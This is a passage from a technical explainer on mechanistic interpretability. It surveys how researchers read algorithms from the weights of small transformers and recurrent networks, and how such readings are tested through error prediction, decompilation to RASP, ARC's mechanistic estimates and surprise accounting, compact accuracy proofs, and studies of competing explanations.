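There are $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ possible combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the feed-forward layer has memorised the correct digit for each, but they acknowledge that they did not test this. They tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its mean. On problems without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the third head and to only 0.08 for either of the others.

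The account also predicted that the model would fail when a carry passes through two pairs of digits that each add up to 9. The model can handle 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one such pair. In 445 + 555, the carry passes through two, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units, three places to its right. The algorithm cannot use digits that far away. Tests confirmed that the model has high loss on these problems.

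A specific wrong answer would be a stricter test of a proposed algorithm than a high loss. For 555 + 446, which is 1001, the 2023 paper's pseudocode gives 0001. But *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives 0901 as the one-layer model's answer, which is what a simpler algorithm would produce if carries never passed through a 9. The two papers therefore differ on part of what the model does, though both correctly describe it as failing on long carries.

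### A carry with three states

The 2024 paper covers 46 models, almost all with two to four layers, and reports that 29 of them made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems. The models have about 10 million parameters, far more than addition requires, since the MicroAdder model adds ten-digit numbers with 57 parameters. Long carries are rare in random problems, so Quirke and colleagues made them more common in the training data.

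In the algorithm they describe, each pair of digits has one of three states. It makes a carry if the sum is at least 10, makes none if the sum is at most 8, and is uncertain if the sum is 9. An uncertain pair takes the state of the pair to its right. For 555 + 448, the states are:

| Place | Sum of the digits | State of this pair | Carry once resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | uncertain | yes |
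| Tens | 9 | uncertain | yes |
| Units | 13 | carry | yes |

The units are never uncertain, because nothing can carry into them. So all the states are resolved by the end of the problem, and the model can begin its answer with the 1 in 1003.

To test this, Quirke and colleagues wrote a program that searches a model for heads and feed-forward layers that could perform each step at a suitable position, then ablates them. The program found every required step in all 27 accurate models that do addition, including those that also do subtraction. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of the 152 units searched and replaced the rest with their means. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy. With resample ablation it kept 62%, and with a random set of 48 units it kept none.

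In four models, they also swapped activations between problems that differ only in the decisive carry. This changed the answer digit that depends on the carry, while swaps between problems with the same carry did not. They do not claim to have found a single head that selects the decisive pair of digits.

Their search initially missed part of the subtraction algorithm. With only the units the search had found, a six-digit model that does addition and subtraction kept about 50% of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive result and 37% on those with a negative result. Restoring about ten attention heads raised these figures to at least 94%. The search had overlooked these heads because several of them deliver the same information, so ablating any one of them has little effect.

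The accurate models use the same algorithm, but the heads that perform each step differ between models, so we couldn't tell from one model's matrices which head to look at in another. Some of the models also calculate an ordinary two-state carry that the algorithm doesn't need.

### A head that seemed to complete brackets

In 2026, another researcher trained a small transformer on texts by Nietzsche, one character at a time, and searched its 24 heads for copying. Each head's score was the sum of the real parts of its OV table's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their magnitudes. This score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, and close to 0 if positive and negative ones balance. The highest score was 0.615, for a head in the last of the six layers, and the next highest was 0.35.

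The OV table suggested that the head had learned something about brackets. The researcher corrected for the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors and found that attending to "(" raises the logit of ")" by 0.556. Attending to ")" lowers the logits of both brackets. A head with this table could close brackets if it attended to the ones still open.

The head generally attended to the most recent opening bracket, whether or not that bracket still needed closing. In "A (B (C) D", for example, it attended more to the second opening bracket, which is already closed, than to the first, which is still open.

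In test sentences, the same head usually performs induction, which means it attends to the character that followed the previous occurrence of the current character. When the researcher changed "cat" to "dog" in one sentence, the attended character changed from "a" to "o". Before these tests, the head had seemed to pair quotation marks, because attending to one strongly raises the logit of another.

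The OV table correctly showed what the head would write if it attended to an open bracket, but the head could not reliably pick one out. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a handful of hand-written sentences. It also does not show that the QK matrix caused the failure. No QK matrix in a late layer could select an open bracket unless an earlier layer had added information to the residual stream about which brackets are open.

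### Translating a transformer into a program

Reading each model by hand is slow, and researchers can easily see a pattern they hope to find. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, February 2026) automates much of the work. RASP is a small programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. The paper's version, D-RASP, uses softmax attention so that it can represent a trained transformer directly.

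A D-RASP program starts with two variables, which record the token and the position number at each place in the input. It has four kinds of operation. "Select" calculates attention scores from two variables, and "aggregate" applies softmax to those scores and uses the resulting weights to average a variable. An elementwise operation replaces a feed-forward layer, and "project" calculates logits.

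For the first layer, the translation uses the same tables as a reading by hand. With $P$ for the table of position vectors, one head needs four select operations, with the matrices

$$E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top, \quad E\,W_{QK}\,P^\top, \quad P\,W_{QK}\,E^\top, \quad P\,W_{QK}\,P^\top$$

In later layers, every path through the earlier heads has its own variable, and the matrices along the path are multiplied together. For example, suppose that a first-layer head moves token information to a position, and a second-layer head uses it there as a query. The score table for comparing it with other tokens is

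$$E\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,E^\top$$

The rows and columns are still tokens, however wide the residual stream is.

Huang and colleagues prove that this program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer if each layer normalisation is linear. To make it linear, they replace the standard deviation $\sigma$ with a constant, as Baroni and colleagues did in GPT-2 models, and fit the constants so that the outputs stay close to the original model's.

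The exact program is usually far too long to read. It has 56 lines for a model with one layer and four heads, but 16,201,616 for a model with four such layers. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A variable can stay where it is or pass through any of the four heads, which gives five versions, and the feed-forward layer produces another variable from each. After four layers, the original two variables become 20,000. Most of the lines are select operations, because each head has one for every pair of variables.

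A second stage therefore searches for a short program that behaves like the model. Each part of the program gets a trainable gate, and training removes as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs similar. The method prunes in several steps, so it never has to write out the whole program. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query".

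Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program's predictions match the model's at every position scored during training. This criterion measures the program's agreement with the model, not its accuracy on the task.

### How often the translation succeeds

Huang and colleagues expected success mainly with models that work on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a task has a short RASP program. They trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the model that generalised best for each task.

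| Kind of task | Tasks | Generalised | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method could not translate any of the models that failed to generalise. The three algorithmic tasks in this group were copying strings with repeated symbols, parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) and binary addition. The method also failed on five language models that did generalise, because each depended on the varying $\sigma$. One of these, which recognises brackets nested up to three deep, is perfectly accurate at every tested length, so failure to extract a program does not mean that the model has learned the task badly.

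The models in that table were selected for generalising well. The success rate was lower when Huang and colleagues retrained the eight algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds each, without choosing the best result:

| Task | Translated | Generalised | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
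| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 8 | 4 |

In total, they translated 56 of the 80 models. Whether a model generalised is a good but imperfect guide to whether it could be translated, since at least three models that did not generalise had short programs and some that did generalise could not be translated.

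Huang and colleagues also tested six models that had learned the training lengths almost perfectly but failed on longer inputs. They required the pruned models to match the originals only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six then met the 90% criterion, but for the other three the match was still close to zero. So a model can almost always answer correctly at the lengths it was trained on without having a short program that this method can find.

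### What the extracted programs do

The program that finds the most frequent character in a string has three lines. It attends equally to the whole string to get each character's share, then uses these shares as logits. Pruning produced the same three lines from both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program.

In the sorting program, the select matrix gives the highest score to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Given "10 15 4 9", the model writes 4, then attends mostly to 9, then to 10, then to 15. The ranking of numbers therefore changes with the query, unlike in the largest-number model, where it was always the same. When no larger number is left, attention spreads out over the input, which causes the feed-forward layer to produce an end token.

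Copying a string without repeated tokens takes two attention steps. In the first, every position stores the token before it. In the second, the model attends to the position whose stored token equals the token it has just written, and copies that position's own token. If the string is "14 23 6 9" and the model has just written 23, it copies the 6, because 23 came before it. The head in the Nietzsche model shows the same induction behaviour, but here the method recovered it automatically.

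For brackets nested up to four deep, the program attends equally to everything and obtains the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. The feed-forward layer then compares them:

- another opening bracket is allowed if the opening brackets exceed the closing ones by fewer than four
- a closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets
- the string may end if the numbers are equal

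Averages contain shares and not counts, but the start token occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much a single bracket adds.

Because there is only one kind of bracket, this model can rely on counting and never has to find the bracket that is still open. The Nietzsche model might also count brackets in some other head and feed-forward layer, so one head's failure to find open brackets does not show that the whole model can't close them.

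The extracted programs are not always fully explained. The sorting program keeps a learned score matrix and a learned function, which Huang and colleagues interpreted from heat maps and sample inputs. This step still relies on human interpretation, although it is easier than usual because the rows and columns stand for tokens.

### A transformer designed to be readable

In *Weights to Code* (January 2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues change the architecture to avoid the difficulty of translating an ordinary transformer. Their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers at each position instead of a residual stream of mixed directions. Every head or feed-forward unit adds a new number to the list without changing the old ones.

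During training, the model gradually replaces weighted averages with definite choices. By the end, each head copies one number from one position, and each feed-forward unit typically reads only two numbers. Zhang and colleagues can then analyse the parts separately. They check whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feed-forward unit, they search for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. Finally, they trace back from the output and assemble the results into a Python program.

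For the parity of two successive bits, this produced

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_tx_{t-1}$$

which is exactly right for bits. The formula is a tidied version of what the model learned. Multiplying out the coefficients printed in the paper, which have two decimal places, gives approximately $0.99x_t + 0.99x_{t-1} - 2.00x_tx_{t-1} + 0.01$. Rounding the result to the nearest whole number gives the same answers.

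The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. An earlier method for recurrent networks, which Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, solved 21. The new programs did badly on two tasks, with 67% accuracy on a division task and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. The benchmark also leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

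These results can't be compared directly with those of Huang and colleagues, who used ordinary transformers and different tasks. A program from the Discrete Transformer shows that training can find a readable solution to a task, but an ordinary transformer might learn a different one.

Even within this architecture, the solution depends on the available parts. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the model normally uses a feed-forward unit to calculate

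$$\max(x_t, x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1} + \max(0,\ x_t - x_{t-1})$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units, the model learned to attend to the larger number and copy it, as the attention-only model that finds the largest number does.

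## How can a reading of the weights be tested?

A reading of the weights is convincing if we can use it to predict something new about the model and then confirm the prediction. For example, we might predict which inputs the model gets wrong, how editing a weight changes its outputs, or how accurate it is. Researchers have calculated accuracy from the weights for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, but ARC has not managed this for a recurrent network with 432 parameters. More than one reading may pass these tests.

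### Predicting errors and edits

Correct answers are weak evidence for a proposed algorithm, because many algorithms give the same correct answers. Errors are stronger evidence, because fewer algorithms make the same ones. Quirke and Barez's account of addition passed such a test when their one-layer model failed on long carries, as the account predicted. For the example head, the exact table predicts the first failure at 405 bits, whereas a head that averaged its tokens equally would first fail at three bits.

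An edit can distinguish these two descriptions without longer inputs. Suppose we change $v_2$ from 0.5 to −0.5. If the head averaged its tokens equally, its output for "1 0 =" would become $(2 - 2 - 0.5)/3 = -0.17$, and the answer would be 0. The actual output is 1.98, because the head gives almost no attention to "=".

The table also predicts what edits do on longer inputs. If we halve $k_1$, from 2 to 1, a "1" gets 20 times the attention of a "0" instead of 403 times. The head then computes OR correctly for up to 21 bits instead of 404.

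We can also calculate the head's accuracy from the table. Of the $2^{405}$ strings of 405 bits, the head gets exactly 405 wrong, the ones with a single 1. The error rate is about $5 \times 10^{-120}$, too low to detect with any feasible amount of sampling.

### ARC's standard for an explanation

In January 2026, ARC proposed this last kind of calculation as its standard. If a model was trained to minimise a particular loss, ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of that loss as an explanation of the model. In its examples, ARC instead estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

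"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a mechanistic estimate as one deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from examples. Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing in the analysis connects the tested inputs to the others.

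Some mechanistic estimates are poor. If a model chooses between ten answers, we could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One test compares the squared error of an estimate made from the weights with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. If a model's true error rate is $p$, estimating it from $N$ random inputs gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. A single estimate can be close by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the model's weights and averages the squared error over many noisy versions.

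The other is surprise accounting, which measures explanations in bits. The total is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we have it. A yes-or-no fact about the network adds one bit if both answers were equally likely. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the example of a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases.

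| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE is less surprising once we know the gate is an OR. The last explanation requires 23 checks on the gates, which together guarantee that the output is TRUE. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

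By this measure, the example head's four permitted inputs hardly need an explanation. Four correct answers amount to four bits, and checking the signs of all six used weights already takes six. A reading that uses a few dozen bits would be worthwhile for the 1,024 ten-bit strings.

The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects that explanations of large networks could be as long and as hard to read as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would use them. ARC wants estimates from these explanations mainly to find rare, dangerous outputs that sampling would miss.

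### A recurrent network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo models that ARC works through are recurrent networks, not transformers. They have no attention, and therefore no QK or OV matrix. Each network updates a hidden vector $h$, which starts at zero, after every number it reads:

$$h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1}W_h + x_tW_x), \qquad \text{scores} = h_n W_{\text{out}}$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. There is one score for each position in the sequence, and the highest score should mark the position of the second-largest number.

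The simplest of these networks has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has $2 + 4 + 4 = 10$ parameters. After analysing the trained network, ARC wrote down a perfect version by hand:

$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

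After the first number, the hidden vector is $(\max(0, x_1),\ \max(0, -x_1))$. Multiplying it by $W_h$ gives $(-x_1,\ x_1)$, whether $x_1$ is positive or negative. The second number adds $(x_2,\ -x_2)$, so the final hidden vector is $(\max(0, x_2 - x_1),\ \max(0, x_1 - x_2))$. The two scores are then $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The first score is higher exactly when $x_1$ is the smaller number.

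The trained weights have the same signs but different sizes. ARC first rescaled the neurons to make the input weights 1 and −1, which doesn't change the outputs. The second score minus the first is then

$$\Delta = a_1x_1 - a_2x_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. The answer is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_1 > x_2$ and negative when $x_1 < x_2$.

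The plane of possible inputs has six regions, each with its own coefficients. The network is always right in four of them. The other two contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the network is always right there only if $a_1 = a_2$. Training made these coefficients equal to within about one part in $2^{11} = 2{,}048$.

We can calculate the error rate from this small mismatch. The network switches between its two answers along a line with slope $a_1/a_2$, which differs from 1 by about $1/2{,}048$. Near a slope of 1, a small difference $\delta$ in slope turns a line by $\delta/2$ radians. The network is therefore wrong in two thin wedges, one in each region, with a combined angle of $\delta$. ARC uses Gaussian inputs, which are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

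$$\frac{1}{2\pi \cdot 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate. Computing it takes only a handful of operations, while ARC says sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs for the same precision.

In surprise accounting, the explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 from the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four entries of $W_h$, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the four safe regions, and 22 from the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions. Almost no surprise remains beyond that. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation used in training, which probably had to bring the nearly equal coefficients together, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The match is the least certain step, because ARC argues for it without measuring it.

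### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5% accurate. With 32 parameters, it is the largest network that ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as a full understanding, but the analysis led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

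ARC has not fully understood the 432-parameter network, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. Checking regions is no longer practical because their number grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC instead looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable function, and described five neurons.

Two of these neurons store the largest number so far as the sum of their values. At each step, the first neuron's value becomes the sum of both previous values. The second's becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the two values added up to the largest number so far before the step, they will also do so after it. The other three neurons compare the latest number with the largest so far, and two of them leave one recent number out of the comparison.

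ARC extended this idea by building a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. It also did not work out how the errors in its approximations add up. So ARC has an algorithm that solves the task, but no explanation of why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

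Readers posted partial analyses in reply. One reader found that a simple formula describes the activity of four neurons well ($R^2 = 0.992$, though closer to 0.95 on some subsets). The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern.

Another reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%, so the errors come from the smaller inputs, which an ideal algorithm would ignore. Keane also combined the network's steps into linear maps, one for each pattern of active neurons, but was unsure whether this met ARC's challenge.

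ARC has since made progress on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of feed-forward networks without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, random networks have no learned algorithm to find. The method also assumes that activations are close to Gaussian, and deviations from this can matter much more after training.

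ARC then launched a contest to improve these methods, and noted that good estimates for trained networks remain difficult "even for tiny models". One entrant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that sampling-based methods beat purely mathematical ones in the first phase, where the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

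### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

The QK and OV tables make it much easier to derive a one-layer transformer's accuracy from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, a width of 32, and no feed-forward layer or biases. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

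A proof here is a calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. The length of a proof is the number of operations it takes. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs.

The structure of the head allows a shorter one. Take an input and a wrong answer that competes with the right one. As in the example head's exact table, each number in the input adds a fixed amount to a total, and the right answer wins if the total is positive. The amounts depend on the last number, because it supplies the query. Leaving position aside, the total for "40 12 55 30" is the average of the totals for

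- "40 40 55 30"
- "12 12 55 30"

If the model gets both of these inputs right, it must also get the original input right. The proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To account for position, it assumes the least favourable order. The tables are calculated only once, so each check also takes little computation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
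|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third also relies on the values in the tables. In the QK tables, the score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the attended number, whatever the last number is. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times the attention of the one below it, and much smaller numbers get so little attention that the proof can treat them as a group.

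The QK table is also very close to rank one, with a first singular value about 620 times the second. Replacing the table with its rank-one approximation still guarantees 67.5%, but using a cruder bound on the part left out lowers the guarantee to 28.4%.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the OV part of the proof much. The OV table copies almost every number, since the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all numbers above about 6. But the researchers don't fully understand how the weights do this with so few dimensions, and the difficulty of shortening the proof showed them this gap in their reading.

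### Worst cases and estimates

Short proofs give weaker guarantees because they have to use worst-case bounds for everything they leave unexplained. Suppose 100 small terms each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If the directions are random, the terms typically add up to about 0.1. In the worst case they add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost always be right, but a proof based only on the sizes of the terms will fail.

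Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately instead of multiplying them first. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. ARC funded this work but considers guarantees of this kind unworkable for large networks.

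ARC's alternative is to treat unexplained parts as random until someone finds a pattern in them. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this to a similar transformer that returns the largest of ten different numbers. The method uses the QK and OV tables to work out how attention scores and output effects are distributed over random inputs, then combines the distributions as if they were independent. It estimated that the model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990.

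That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any guess close to 1 would have been nearly right. In a harder test, Wu added random noise to every parameter to produce 100 different models and found that the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Unlike a proof, the method provides no way to tell when an estimate is too high.

### Several explanations for the same network

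Even a perfect match with the model's behaviour may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on feed-forward networks small enough for an extensive search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as:

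- "a or b, but not both"
- "a without b, or b without a"

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with that neuron's activity, and found 536 on average.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. To test whether certain neurons carry out a step of an algorithm, they replaced those neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

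Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits, and the researchers could not search the earlier ones.

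Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. A circuit that works alone may fail when other parts of the network are present, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with the six parts that predict "her". Their stricter rule would probably reject many of the 85 circuits. But replacing neurons' values is already a more demanding test, and 159 matches remained.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses:

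- We may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the model. Defenders of one method took this position after critics showed that its interventions could activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- We could prefer the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity did not single one out.
- We could require an explanation to cover every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out.
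- Large models trained on complex data might be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but want someone to show why it would be true.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses a related problem with an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without first finding out what that interpretation is.

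### What the weights settle

The weights and architecture determine the output for every input, including inputs the task never uses. If two descriptions of the model imply different outputs for some input, or different effects for some edit, we can calculate which one is right. We can't use the weights to choose between descriptions that match on every input and edit and differ only in their names for the intermediate steps.

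We can also learn little about the training data from the weights. Nobody trained the example head, but we can't tell that from its eight numbers. A trained model may contain clues, such as an embedding row that training never changed, but we need to know the row's initial value to recognise it.

We also can't tell from one model's weights why training arrived at this solution rather than another. That requires comparing many training runs. All 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained find the largest number in the same way, but when Huang and colleagues translated string-copying models into programs, they got several different ones.
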